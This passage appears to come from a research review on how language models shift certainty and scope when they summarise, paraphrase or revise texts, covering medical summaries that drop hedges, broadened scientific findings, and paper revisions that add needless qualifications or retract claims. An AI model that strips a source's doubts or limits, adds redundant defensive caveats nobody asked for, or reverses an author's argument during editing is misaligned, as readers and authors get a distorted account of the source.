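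Individual sentences followed the same pattern. Once a radiology sentence sounded more certain than the original, it rarely returned to its old level, whereas a sentence that had become less certain often became more certain later. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) was rewritten to say that effusions "may be present", and then that they "are present". The first rewrite hardly changed the meaning, but the second removed the doubt and left no hedge from which a later paraphrase could restore it.

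The radiology sentences contained 4.84 hedges and similar markers per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings. This gave models more to remove in later rounds, which could explain why certainty kept rising only in the radiology sentences. The two collections also differ in subject, style and prompts, so Belem and colleagues treat this as only a possible explanation.

### Evidence from other research groups

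In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) also found a shift in the same direction, this time in medical documents and without using an LLM judge. They used 1,200 documents, including discharge summaries, X-ray and other radiology reports, and pathology reports. A program searched these for words that express certainty or doubt, such as "possible", "likely" or "no evidence of", and linked each to the condition it described, which gave 9,184 pairs. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b) then summarised the documents for a colleague taking over the patient's care, or rewrote them in plain language for the patient.

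With ordinary instructions, the models mentioned 33% to 55% of the conditions. Of those they mentioned, 38% to 45% lost the original marker and became definite assertions. Another 4% to 6% became more certain without becoming definite, and only 1% to 2% became less certain.

The imbalance runs in the same direction as in Belem and colleagues' results, but the benchmark probably exaggerates it. It includes no firm positive statements, such as "the patient has pneumonia", so it could not test whether models add hedges to them. The low rate of added doubt therefore applies only to statements that were already uncertain or negative. Negative statements such as "no pneumonia" make up 35% of the pairs. If a model tells a patient "you do not have pneumonia", a search for listed markers may miss the negation and count the sentence as a definite assertion. Human reviewers found that the program had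 correctly extracted only 82% of sampled pairs.

The two groups got different results for simplification. Du and colleagues found slightly more definite assertions in the versions for patients than in the summaries for clinicians. In Belem and colleagues' single sentences, simplifying changed certainty less often than paraphrasing did for four of the five models. Their simplification prompt asked models to keep all clinical information and add no interpretation, but their paraphrase prompt did not, so a loose instruction may be a greater risk than plain language.

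Medical notes also provide indirect evidence. *Ambient AI* tools draft them from the conversation between clinician and patient, and the clinician then edits the draft. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) counted hedges in passages that clinicians had replaced. The clinicians removed 6,990 hedges and added 10,381, and they were more likely to add hedging to a passage that had none than to remove all of it from a passage that had some. The drafts may have been too certain, but the clinicians may also have added doubts they never voiced during the visit.

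In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), models summarised transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos about health. The summaries contained slightly more formal hedges than the transcripts but fewer conversational ones, and fewer hedges overall. Some of the lost hedges may have been ordinary spoken hesitation, and removing those would not make a medical claim much firmer.

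*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) provides a clearer counterexample. When gpt-oss-120b rewrote scientific claims, it commonly added hedges before numbers, so that "30%" became "roughly 30%". In Du and colleagues' test, the same model had turned 38% to 43% of the retained conditions into definite assertions. Both results can hold because doubt about a number is different from doubt about whether something is true. Pei and Jurgens found that readers' overall impression of certainty depends much more on the second kind of doubt.

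The most extreme loss of hedges comes from *EAIR* (2026), in which AI agents pass information to one another in a simulated company. In one scenario, 137 of the 146 first summaries assessed (94%) dropped a manager's hedge. That rate covers a single type of handoff, so it doesn't estimate how often summaries in general drop hedges. The scope of the manager's message drifted in at most 3.3% of cases at any step, so a summary can lose nearly all of its source's doubt and still apply to the same things.

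## Do summaries apply findings to more people and situations than were studied?

Conversely, a summary can keep a finding's hedge but drop the limits on its scope. If "In 212 adults with migraine, the drug may have shortened attacks" becomes "The drug may shorten migraine attacks", the word "may" remains, but the claim now seems to cover everyone with migraine, including children.

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), the largest study of this kind of change, compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts.

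### Three ways to broaden a finding

Peters and Chin-Yee took the 25 most recent research abstracts from each of eight journals as of December 2023. Four were medical (*The Lancet*, *The New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*) and four covered other sciences (*Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Human Behaviour* and *Psychological Science in the Public Interest*). The models wrote 4,300 summaries of these abstracts. Three models also wrote 600 summaries of 100 full articles about clinical studies. Experts had already summarised the same articles for clinicians in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which allowed a comparison with human writers.

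Two researchers then looked for three shifts, which the paper illustrates with cases like these:

| Shift | Original | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Specific or quantified result to generic | Disinformation "had strong detrimental effects on participants' climate change beliefs" | Disinformation "significantly undermines individuals' beliefs in climate change" (ChatGPT-4) |
| Past tense to present | Caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats | Caffeinated coffee "does not significantly increase" them (ChatGPT-3.5) |
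| Description to recommendation | The results support "the use of the Mediterranean diet in secondary prevention" | The diet "should be considered" as a preferred approach for patients with cardiovascular disease (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

The coffee summary begins with "The results suggest that", although the original reported the result without a hedge. The summary therefore sounds less certain than its source, even though its claim applies more widely. Peters and Chin-Yee note that the broadened claims often contained hedges such as "suggests" or "may".

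The coders called a text "generalised" if any of its conclusions was a generic statement, was in the present tense or recommended an action. A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, recoded 100 of them. Agreement was high (κ between 0.79 and 0.95) and far better than in the studies that asked people to rate certainty, which is unsurprising because identifying a verb's tense takes less judgement than rating certainty.

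However, the combined measure mostly tracks tense, because the paper defines generics as present tense and recommendations are normally in the present tense too. For the four older models, where the paper lists each shift separately, the number of summaries that became "generalised" equals the number that moved from past to present tense in every condition. Shifts to generics were usually more frequent than shifts in tense, but some happened in summaries of abstracts that already had a present-tense conclusion, and these did not raise the total.

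### Which models broadened findings most

Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many summaries contained one when the prompt simply asked for a summary. The researchers started testing the first four models in 2024 and tested the other six in March 2025.

| Model | Generalised summaries (of 100) | Change from the abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | +14 |
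| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | +30 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 51 | +31 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | −1 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | +45 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | +21 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 89 | +69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | +11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | +20 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | +26 |

In the paper's headline result, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases across three prompts. Most models did worst when the prompt asked them to avoid inaccuracies. The percentages are the share of summaries that broadened a finding minus the share that narrowed one. For example, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 100 abstracts and narrowed 3, which gives the 45 in the table.

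Newer models often overgeneralized more than older ones. The increase in overgeneralized claims more than doubled from Llama 2 to Llama 3.3, and it was larger for ChatGPT-4o than for GPT-4 Turbo, though ChatGPT-4.5 did better than both. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training on human ratings is partly responsible, because raters may favor confident and widely applicable answers.

The paper singles out Claude as the most faithful model family because none of its three versions differed significantly from the abstracts. The evidence for this is weak for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It produced twice as many generalised conclusions as the abstracts contained, and only one fewer than ChatGPT-4.5, which the paper lists among the models that overgeneralise. The p-values were 0.064 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5, and neither meets the threshold of 0.025 that the researchers had set to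 allow for multiple tests. The number of generalised conclusions also rose with each Claude version tested, from 19 to 31 to 40.

You can't tell much about whether a model broadens findings from how it handles certainty. Llama 3.3 broadened the findings of far more medical abstracts than any other model here, but when Belem and colleagues had it paraphrase single scientific findings, it raised and lowered certainty about equally often. The tasks differed, and Llama did inflate certainty in whole abstracts, but a developer who tested only single sentences for certainty would have missed that its main fault was broadening findings.

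The results for medicine may not carry over to other fields. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 already contained a generalised conclusion, including 88 of the 100 non-medical ones, so models had little room to broaden those. Subtracting the medical counts from the totals suggests that 91 of GPT-4 Turbo's non-medical summaries and 83 of Llama 2's contained a generalised conclusion. Almost all the evidence of broadening therefore comes from medical abstracts, and the researchers tested the six newer models on medical texts only. Leading medical journals prefer the past tense for results, so the study may partly have measured models abandoning that convention.

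### Comparison with human summaries

When GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarised full articles, their summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion compared with the human-written *Journal Watch* summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The human-written summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

Odds are the number of cases with a feature divided by the number without it, so an odds ratio of 4.85 does not mean that the models generalised in five times as many summaries. If half of the human summaries had contained a generalised conclusion, their odds would be 1, and the models' odds would be 4.85, which corresponds to 83% of their summaries.

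The odds ratios also vary widely between models. The paper's regression coefficients give odds ratios of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo accessed through its API, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Two thirds of the 600 summaries came from versions of GPT-4 Turbo, so the combined ratio understates the gap for the newer models.

*Journal Watch* is a demanding comparison because experts write it for other experts. University press officers would probably have generalised more, since Sumner's group found that they often exaggerated results.

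### New recommendations

When a model's summary turns a description of what happened into a recommendation, it adds a directive that was not in the source. This is evidence against the idea that models always soften directives.

Summaries rarely added a recommendation, though, and slightly more often removed one. Peters and Chin-Yee give separate rates only for the four older models. Across all combinations of model and prompt, 40 of 1,600 summaries (2.5%) gained a recommendation and 58 (3.6%) lost one. With the plain prompt, all four models removed recommendations more often than they added them. When the prompt asked for accuracy, the two models tested added 17 and removed 13. None of these differences is large enough to show whether models tend to add or remove recommendations.

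The category is also loose. One abstract reported that a vein procedure for patients with severely blocked leg arteries "was safe and could be performed successfully". DeepSeek called the procedure "a safe and effective treatment option", and the paper lists this as a shift to a recommendation, although the sentence contains no instruction to do anything. The coding also doesn't account for the strength of advice, so a change from "must" to "should" would not count.

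### Later models

All ten models date from early 2025 or earlier. No later study has repeated the experiment on current models at a similar scale, but three pieces of evidence are relevant to them.

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, an essay about the study, Grawitch describes trying the study's three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same kinds of generalisation did not reliably appear. Grawitch calls the check anecdotal, and it used only one text, the Peters and Chin-Yee article itself.

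In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) offered people and two models four ways to report a statistically significant result with a medium effect. ChatGPT-5 picked the bare generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment", in 52% of its answers, compared with 6% of people. Most people preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and so did DeepSeek-V3.1. A preference in a multiple-choice question may not carry over to summaries, but this result suggests that OpenAI's models still favored generics.

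The most recent evidence concerns research agents, which search for documents and combine them into a report. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven of them. For each main conclusion in a report, the study's program collects supporting and opposing evidence from all the documents the report cites. An LLM judge then scores the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). On the largest of four question sets, the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

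A recurring fault in these reports was what the paper calls "scope expansion". For example, one report stated that models based on self-attention need substantially fewer parameters and are less prone to overfitting. The sources supported some advantages in particular comparisons, but also showed that self-attention image models often have at least as many parameters as their rivals and can overfit more easily when data are scarce.

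The score behind these percentages penalises overconfident wording and missing counter-evidence as well as overly broad scope. The percentages are probably also too high, because a person who rescored a sample gave a 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the judge had scored 3 or more. Still, the gaps between systems are large, and Claude's advantage from the 2025 study does not appear here.

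Some of the overstatement may occur because the systems often don't open the sources they cite. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2% of the pages it cited and GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19%, so both worked mostly from search results. Most of the overstatement remained when Singha Roy and colleagues gave both systems the full documents. The share of conclusions scoring 3 or more fell from 61% to 51% for Sonnet 5 and from 29% to 23% for Luna.

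### Are generics errors?

Grawitch accepts that models depart from the wording of abstracts but doubts that every change is a mistake. Abstracts are deliberately cautious, and the discussion section of the same article often goes much further. People also read summaries to find out what a result means, so some broadening may be appropriate. On this view, the study measures how closely a summary follows its source's wording, so its results can't show whether a broader claim is an exaggeration or a reasonable inference.

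Two of the paper's examples would count equally as overgeneralisations, but only the second could plausibly affect how somebody prescribes a drug. In the first, an abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of certain cancers among adults with obesity. DeepSeek kept the population and the cautious verb but changed the tense, writing that surgery "is associated" with a lower incidence. In the second, a trial found that weekly dulaglutide at two specific doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, which leaves out the doses, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week period.

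Scientists often use generics. Bowker, in *A Problem for Generic Generalisations in Scientific Communication*, cites a survey in which 89% of 1,149 psychology articles had at least one in the title, highlights or abstract. Bowker argues that generics are useful. "Giving up red meat reduces the risk of bowel cancer" is easy to understand and points to a causal link, whereas "in this study, we found lower rates" could describe a coincidence. Careful wording could therefore lead readers to underestimate a well-supported result.

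Lemeire, in *Why Use Generic Language in Science?*, adds that a generic claim can be suitably vague. Physicists can agree that "sound waves carry gravitational mass" before they know the exact conditions. But this doesn't justify a model removing the conditions when it summarises a clinical trial, because the source has already stated them. Lemeire also warns that outsiders can misread generic claims that experts understand. The title "Americans overestimate social class mobility" means that the average American estimate was too high, but a newcomer may think it means that most Americans get it wrong.

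Peters and Chin-Yee agree that generics can be justified and helpful, and they did not assess whether the broader claims were true. They judge a summary by what the reader asked for. Somebody who asks only for a summary wants the claims in the text, which its authors may have kept narrow because their evidence went no further. The *Journal Watch* results support this standard, since the experts shortened whole articles without generalising significantly more than the articles did. Grawitch replies that summaries for clinicians are unusually cautious.

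Grawitch's objection is a good reason not to read the 26% to 73% as an error rate. A change of tense alone may matter little to the public, because lay readers in *Generics in science communication* also applied past-tense findings more broadly than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. The objection is weaker when a summary omits the dose, the duration or the people studied, because someone who reads only the summary cannot recover those details.

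The writer of a summary can't always know how readers will use it. Bowker describes how a Swiss health official said in April 2020 that "children are not infectious", to explain why grandparents could hug their grandchildren again. For that question, it made little difference whether children never passed on the coronavirus or only rarely did. But others then quoted the remark in debates about reopening schools, where many children mix and even rare transmission could matter. Bowker proposes using a narrower generic statement, such as "Children with COVID-19 pose a low risk to their grandparents", which is just as easy to understand but much harder to apply to schools.

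## When do models add caution or withdraw claims instead?

Most models make findings firmer or broader when asked to restate, shorten or simplify a text. Asking a model to make a text withstand criticism can have the opposite effect. The main evidence comes from Liao and colleagues, who in autumn 2026 had twelve models revise paragraphs from research papers. Recent GPT versions often narrowed the papers' claims, and the newest sometimes withdrew them.

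### Revising papers for peer review

Liao and colleagues took 77 paragraphs from 20 peer-reviewed computer science papers. The papers had all appeared online before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so their authors had written them without a chatbot. Each paragraph compared its paper's work with earlier research, stated the work's contributions, analysed results or discussed what the results meant.

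Each model received one paragraph, a sentence explaining where in the paper it came from, and instructions to write a version that would withstand peer review at a leading conference. The table gives the share of the authors' 482 claims that each model softened (weakened or limited to the tested settings) or retracted. The last column gives the number of ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, which was 0.04 in the original paragraphs.

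| Model | Softened (%) | Retracted (%) | Ungrounded qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15 | 0.6 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24 | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20 | 0.6 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28 | 0.6 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38 | 7.9 | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
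| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Grok 4.7 | 17 | 1.0 | 0.23 |

Softening grew gradually over the GPT series, but retraction jumped with GPT-6 Astra, which retracted 38 claims (7.9%), compared with one (0.2%) for GPT-4o. GPT-6 Astra retracted at least one claim in about 40% of the paragraphs that analysed results. The exact counts are uncertain, but GPT-6 Astra also had the most retractions when two other models did the coding.

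In this experiment, the GPT versions from 5.1 onwards ran with high reasoning effort and Claude Opus 5.5 ran without extended thinking, so part of the gap between developers could come from the settings. Reasoning effort can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-5.1 had the same setting as GPT-6 Astra but softened no more claims than GPT-4o.

One paper introduced ALTI, a method for working out which input words a model's prediction depended on. GPT-5.5 limited the paper's general claim of superiority to "the evaluated configurations", and GPT-6 Astra limited it too. The authors also found better results on some datasets and called this expected because those datasets were simpler. GPT-6 Astra rejected that explanation, writing that the pattern might be related to input length but that the comparisons did not separate length from other features of the datasets. In another paper,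 the authors concluded that their method for communication between AI agents "is a general model". GPT-6 Astra wrote that the findings "do not establish general applicability".

About 70% of the ungrounded qualifications that GPT-6 Astra wrote stated what the results do not show or how readers should not interpret them. Many of these sentences contain no hedge. For example, "The results do not establish X" is a firm statement about the evidence, so a program that counts words such as "may" and "possibly" could miss the largest change in the paragraph.

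### Which requests make models more cautious?

The authors' paragraphs were mostly confident, so there was more room to lower their certainty than to raise it. To find out whether the request mattered, Liao and colleagues gave the same paragraphs to six of the models with different instructions. Every prompt also forbade new results, numbers and citations. These are the results for GPT-6 Astra:

| Request | Softened (%) | Retracted (%) |
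|---|---|---|
| Polish the paragraph | 9 | 0.2 |
| Polish it for an internal report | 7 | 0.2 |
| Polish it for a leading conference | 11 | 0.0 |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 33 | 6.0 |
| Address the concerns a reviewer is likely to raise | 33 | 9.5 |
| Maximise the chances of acceptance | 20 | 0.8 |
| Make it hold up under review by harsh reviewers | 33 | 5.8 |
| Make it scientifically accurate | 31 | 6.6 |
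| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31 | 3.1 |

None of the six models added ungrounded qualifications when polishing, even when the prompt mentioned a leading conference. Neither did any of the twelve models in a separate test with an even shorter polishing prompt. GPT-6 Astra softened three times as many claims for peer review as for polishing. The paragraphs were the same throughout, so their confident wording cannot explain the difference.

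Naming a reviewer's likely concerns in the prompt had the strongest effect. It led even GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5, which otherwise added few qualifications, to add some. Asking the model to maximise the chances of acceptance had much less effect, although it implies the same conference and reviewers. The models seem to respond more to the prospect of specific criticism than to the stakes for the author.

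Models also add qualifications when asked to check for scientific accuracy. Liao and colleagues later tested the last two requests in the table on three models, and reran the ordinary peer-review prompt on two of them for comparison. When asked for scientific accuracy, GPT-6 Astra added 0.61 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, compared with 0.77 in the peer-review rerun. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 added about as many for accuracy as for review. The accuracy prompt still mentioned a conference submission, which may have led the models to edit for reviewers. But mentioning the same conference in a request to polish had no such effect, so the request to check the claims must have made a difference.

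A model given only one paragraph has little evidence to check the claims against. It can detect that an explanation goes beyond the numbers in the paragraph, but it can't check whether another part of the paper supports it. Asking for claims "as strongly as the evidence warrants" helped somewhat. GPT-6 Astra retracted half as many claims as in the peer-review rerun, but softened almost as many. That instruction allows a model to strengthen claims as well as weaken them. Liao and colleagues tracked strengthened claims but published no rates for them, so it is unclear whether any of these requests also strengthened some claims.

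The missing rates matter most for polishing, because a rewrite with no added qualifications may still have lost some of the author's own hedges. *Paper Pilot* (2026), which describes a system for writing scientific manuscripts, gave two models suitably hedged paragraphs and the data behind them, and asked for a version "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". All 45 revisions drifted from the evidence. The models removed hedges from every paragraph, and one of them, GPT-4o-mini, added 54 superlatives. The two results are compatible, because asking for "compelling" text encourages stronger claims than asking only for "polish", and GPT-4o-mini is an old model. They suggest that an author who asks for help with a journal submission may get inflated claims or needless doubts, depending on a few words in the prompt.

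A small study suggests that models also add caution outside academic writing. Chang (2026), in *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections*, had GPT-6.1 Sol expand 25 short business drafts into "rigorous" reports of about 500 words for a supervisor. The prompt did not mention a reviewer. The reports contained 59 new defensive statements, such as denials of claims the drafts never made. One draft set a target of cutting the average processing time from 14 days to five. Its report included a new statement that delivering the technology would not by itself show that the project had met its objectives.

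When Chang told the model that it didn't need to consider doubts or claims from outside the draft, the number of new defensive statements fell from 59 to 1. This suggests that the model was raising its own objections and then answering them. However, the word "rigorous" may have encouraged this, and a model asked to turn a short draft into 500 words has to add something. Another language model identified the defensive statements, and no human checked the results.

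### Repeated review and revision

Some writers go further and ask a model to criticise a draft, then fix the problems it found. Liao and colleagues tested this over three rounds. In each round, a model listed the main weaknesses of a paragraph, as a peer reviewer would, then revised the paragraph to address them. It could not add results, analyses or citations. The table compares each version with the original paragraph.

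| Model | Retracted, round 1 (%) | Round 2 | Round 3 | Dropped, round 1 (%) | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.8 | 14.5 | 10.2 | 7 | 27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.3 | 24.3 | 19.1 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.3 | 21.4 | 17.4 | 8 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 9 | 24 |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withdrew almost no claims in single rewrites, but after one round of self-review they withdrew 11% and 18%, respectively. In one paper, the claim that a network "has better stability properties" became "we therefore do not claim" that it does.

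The procedure partly causes this result. If a reviewer says that a claim lacks evidence and the model isn't allowed to add any, narrowing or withdrawing the claim is an obvious response. But under the same rules, Claude Opus 5.5 retracted far fewer claims, though it also added qualifications.

By the third round, more than a quarter of the authors' claims had disappeared from the GPT models' versions altogether. A paragraph can't retract a claim that it no longer mentions, so the lower retraction rates in that round don't mean that the models restored what they had withdrawn. Liao and colleagues read twelve of the dropped claims. In about a third, the model had replaced the claim with a statement that the evidence did not establish it, or with a disclaimer of novelty. About half had disappeared as the model turned the paragraph into definitions and statements of scope.

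The paragraphs also grew to two or three times their original length. GPT-6 Astra's versions averaged 4.6 ungrounded qualifications after the first round and 5.2 after the third, even though the rate per 100 words fell. In later rounds, Claude Opus 5.5 broke the rules in a different way, by adding citations to systems published after the paper.

In a control experiment, three of the models only polished the paragraph in each round. They retracted at most 0.6% of the claims, and the paragraphs became slightly shorter. Repetition alone therefore didn't cause the retreat. Belem and colleagues found that repeated paraphrasing made radiology sentences more and more certain, so repeated rewriting can make a text more or less certain, depending on what the model does in each round.

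### Is the added caution warranted?

Withdrawing an exaggerated claim helps the author, so Liao and colleagues had two doctoral students compare rewrites with the full papers. The rewrites came from the prompt about a reviewer's likely concerns, under which GPT-6 Astra had retracted the most claims in a single rewrite. The students worked independently, without knowing which model or prompt had produced the text.

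Both students thought that GPT-6 Astra had changed 48 of the 58 claims they checked. They agreed that 28 of these changes were warranted and that 10 were unnecessary, and either disagreed or gave other verdicts on the rest. Their verdicts depended heavily on whether the paper supported the original claim:

- **Overstated or contradicted claims:** all 20 changes were warranted.
- **Supported claims:** all 4 changes were unnecessary.
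- **Explanations that the results neither confirmed nor refuted:** of 15 changes, both students called 6 warranted and 4 unnecessary.

The students judged the full retractions even more favorably. Of the 18 changes that both students called retractions, they agreed that 13 were warranted and only one was unnecessary. None of the 18 withdrew a claim that both considered supported. The students also thought GPT-6 Astra was right to withdraw the explanation in the ALTI paper, because the paper never separated input length from other features of the datasets.

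One of the unnecessary changes shows the risk of judging a claim from a single paragraph. A paper on plain-language summaries said that those in the journal *eLife* simplified the research more. GPT-6 Astra replied that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". The objection was reasonable based on that paragraph, but the paper also reported readability scores that supported the claim.

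These results are good evidence that GPT-6 Astra often withdraws claims for sound reasons, but they provide little evidence about softening, which is much more common. Under the same prompt, the model softened about 160 claims and retracted 46. The students' sample included only 12 claims that the coder had not marked as retracted. We also can't tell from the sample how many exaggerated claims the model left alone.

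The students judged the added qualifications less favorably. They reviewed 60, of which 36 were by GPT-6 Astra and 12 each by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. They agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. A redundant qualification is true but adds nothing for a careful reader, often because the original paragraph had already hedged or limited the claim. For example, if a paper says that a method performed best on two named datasets, a careful reader does not need another sentence saying that it might not perform best on others.

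Liao and colleagues considered two explanations: that the model corrects exaggeration, and that it protects the text from an imagined reviewer. The retractions fit the first explanation fairly well. The redundant qualifications fit the second better, since they make a text harder to criticise without making it more accurate. These qualifications also appeal more to AI reviewers than to human readers. An author can't simply accept or reject all of a model's caution, because the same rewrite may correct a real exaggeration in one sentence and add a pointless disclaimer in the next.

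Liao and colleagues also had the models write paragraphs from a list of a paper's methods and results, without showing them the original text. GPT-6 Astra again added the most ungrounded qualifications, with at least one in every discussion paragraph. This prompt named a leading conference but did not mention review. Because the model had no claims to weaken, the result reflects how it writes rather than how it treats other people's claims.

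### Lower certainty in news rewrites

Models can also lower certainty when nobody asks them to check anything. When Belem and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite scientific findings as news, it made 31.0% of them less certain and 15.1% more certain. But 16.2% of its radiology paraphrases were more certain than the original, and only 2.8% were less certain.

The smaller GPT-5.4-mini also lowered certainty more often than it raised it in news. The judge was GPT-5.4-mini itself, but a trained classifier from outside the GPT family also found more decreases (16.4%) than increases (10.8%). The classifier is poor at detecting increases in certainty, which could make any model seem cautious. However, it found more increases than decreases in the news rewrites of the other five models it scored, which makes its result for GPT-5.4-mini more credible. Belem and colleagues published no such check for the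 full-size GPT-5.4.

The source sentences may partly explain why the news and radiology results differ, because the radiology sample had far more hedges to remove. But the sources can't explain why GPT-5.4 was more cautious than other models on the news task. Claude Opus 4.7 received the same findings and prompt, and it raised certainty more often than it lowered it.

How GPT-5.4 changes certainty therefore varies with the type of text. It tended to add doubt to news, but it left the certainty of about 81% of the radiology sentences unchanged and raised it in most of the others. Tests on news alone would not have predicted how it rewrites medical reports.

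### Neutral essays

A text can also become less committed because its writer stops taking a side. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They let 55 of them, chosen at random, use GPT-4o-mini, and the other 45 wrote without a model. Twenty-eight of the 55 either didn't use the model or used it lightly, for instance to find arguments or get feedback. The other 27 had it write a large part of the essay.

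GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among the heavy users than among people who wrote without a model. For example, if 20% of the essays written without a model had been neutral, about 34% of the heavy users' essays would have been.

The experiment assigned people access to a model, but they decided how much to use it. People with no strong opinion may have been more willing to let the model write, in which case some of the heavy users' essays would have been neutral even without it. Most essays also had no earlier draft to compare them with, so the study can't show that the model changed what a particular person had meant to say.

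A neutral stance is different from a hedge. A hedge makes a writer less committed to an answer, whereas a neutral writer doesn't choose one. Three invented sentences show the difference:

- "Money makes people happier" takes a side without a hedge.
- "Money probably makes people happier" takes the same side with a hedge.
- "Money makes some people happier and others more anxious" takes neither side, and has no hedge.

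Changing the first sentence to the second is certainty deflation. Changing it to the third replaces the answer with a different claim, stated just as firmly. A hedge count would not detect this replacement, and a judge that compares how firmly two texts make the same claim would have no shared claim to compare. Deflation and replacement can also occur together. One participant, who had asked the model only for feedback, concluded that whether happiness requires money "may depend entirely on the individual". The essay is neutral, and "may" also hedges its conclusion.

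The increase in neutral essays therefore doesn't show that models add hedges. Models don't always make arguments more neutral when they edit a finished draft, either. Abdulhai and colleagues also had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, and found that the edits tended to move the essays towards support for the technology. One draft gave the arguments on both sides before concluding in favour of self-driving cars. GPT-5-mini cut most of the opposing arguments and stated the conclusion more firmly.

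Another student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude Haiku, instructed to revise the essay for grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits and that America "is not ready" until it can introduce the cars efficiently. The edit reversed the student's reason, removed "perhaps" and added a condition.

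## Has published science lost hedges since ChatGPT appeared?

Most models make findings sound more certain when they paraphrase or summarise them. If many researchers now use models to draft and polish papers, published abstracts should contain fewer hedges than before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Four large studies have looked for this change. Three found fewer hedges, while the fourth got mixed results, with hedges increasing in medical preprints. All four compare abstracts from different years because nobody has the earlier drafts.

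### Machine-learning conferences

*SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) covers 44,946 papers from four machine-learning conferences between 2020 and 2025, including 16,754 from before ChatGPT and 28,192 from after. The researchers counted ten hedges, including "may", "might", "suggest" and "likely", and seven assertive verbs, including "show", "demonstrate" and "outperform". Hedges fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive verbs barely changed, from 9.29 to 9.25.

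The percentage makes the change sound bigger than it is. Abstracts averaged 177 words in both periods, so hedges fell from about one in every three abstracts to one in every four. If you picked one abstract at random from each period, the older one would have the higher rate of hedges about 54% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if nothing had changed.

Hedging also declined within the two conferences that appear in both periods, by 31.1% at NeurIPS and 20.7% at ICLR. The two conferences that appear only in the later period therefore don't explain the overall fall.

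Jang and colleagues argue that if research norms had changed, assertive verbs should have become more common as hedges became rarer. They therefore see the one-sided change as consistent with models removing caution. This argument is weak because changing "may improve accuracy" to "improves accuracy" removes a hedge without adding any of the seven verbs, whether the reason is a model, a new norm or better evidence. A simple before-and-after comparison also can't distinguish a sudden change from a decline that had already begun.

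### Changes in the trend

Hubarava and Ineichen (2026) took earlier trends into account in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*. They analysed the abstracts of 638,937 preprints, papers that researchers post online, usually before peer review. Three of the four collections came from the server arXiv and covered artificial intelligence, statistics and quantitative biology from January 2015 to April 2026. The fourth came from the medical server medRxiv and began in June 2019.

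Their method, an interrupted time series, fits one straight line to the months before ChatGPT and another to the months after it:

> yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Iₜ + β₃Tₜ + εₜ

Here yₜ is the average share of words in month t's abstracts that are hedges. β₀ is the starting level, and β₁ is the change per month before ChatGPT. Iₜ switches from 0 to 1 in November 2022, so β₂ measures any sudden jump that month. Tₜ counts the months since then, so β₃ measures how much the monthly change shifted after ChatGPT. εₜ is the difference between yₜ and the fitted lines.

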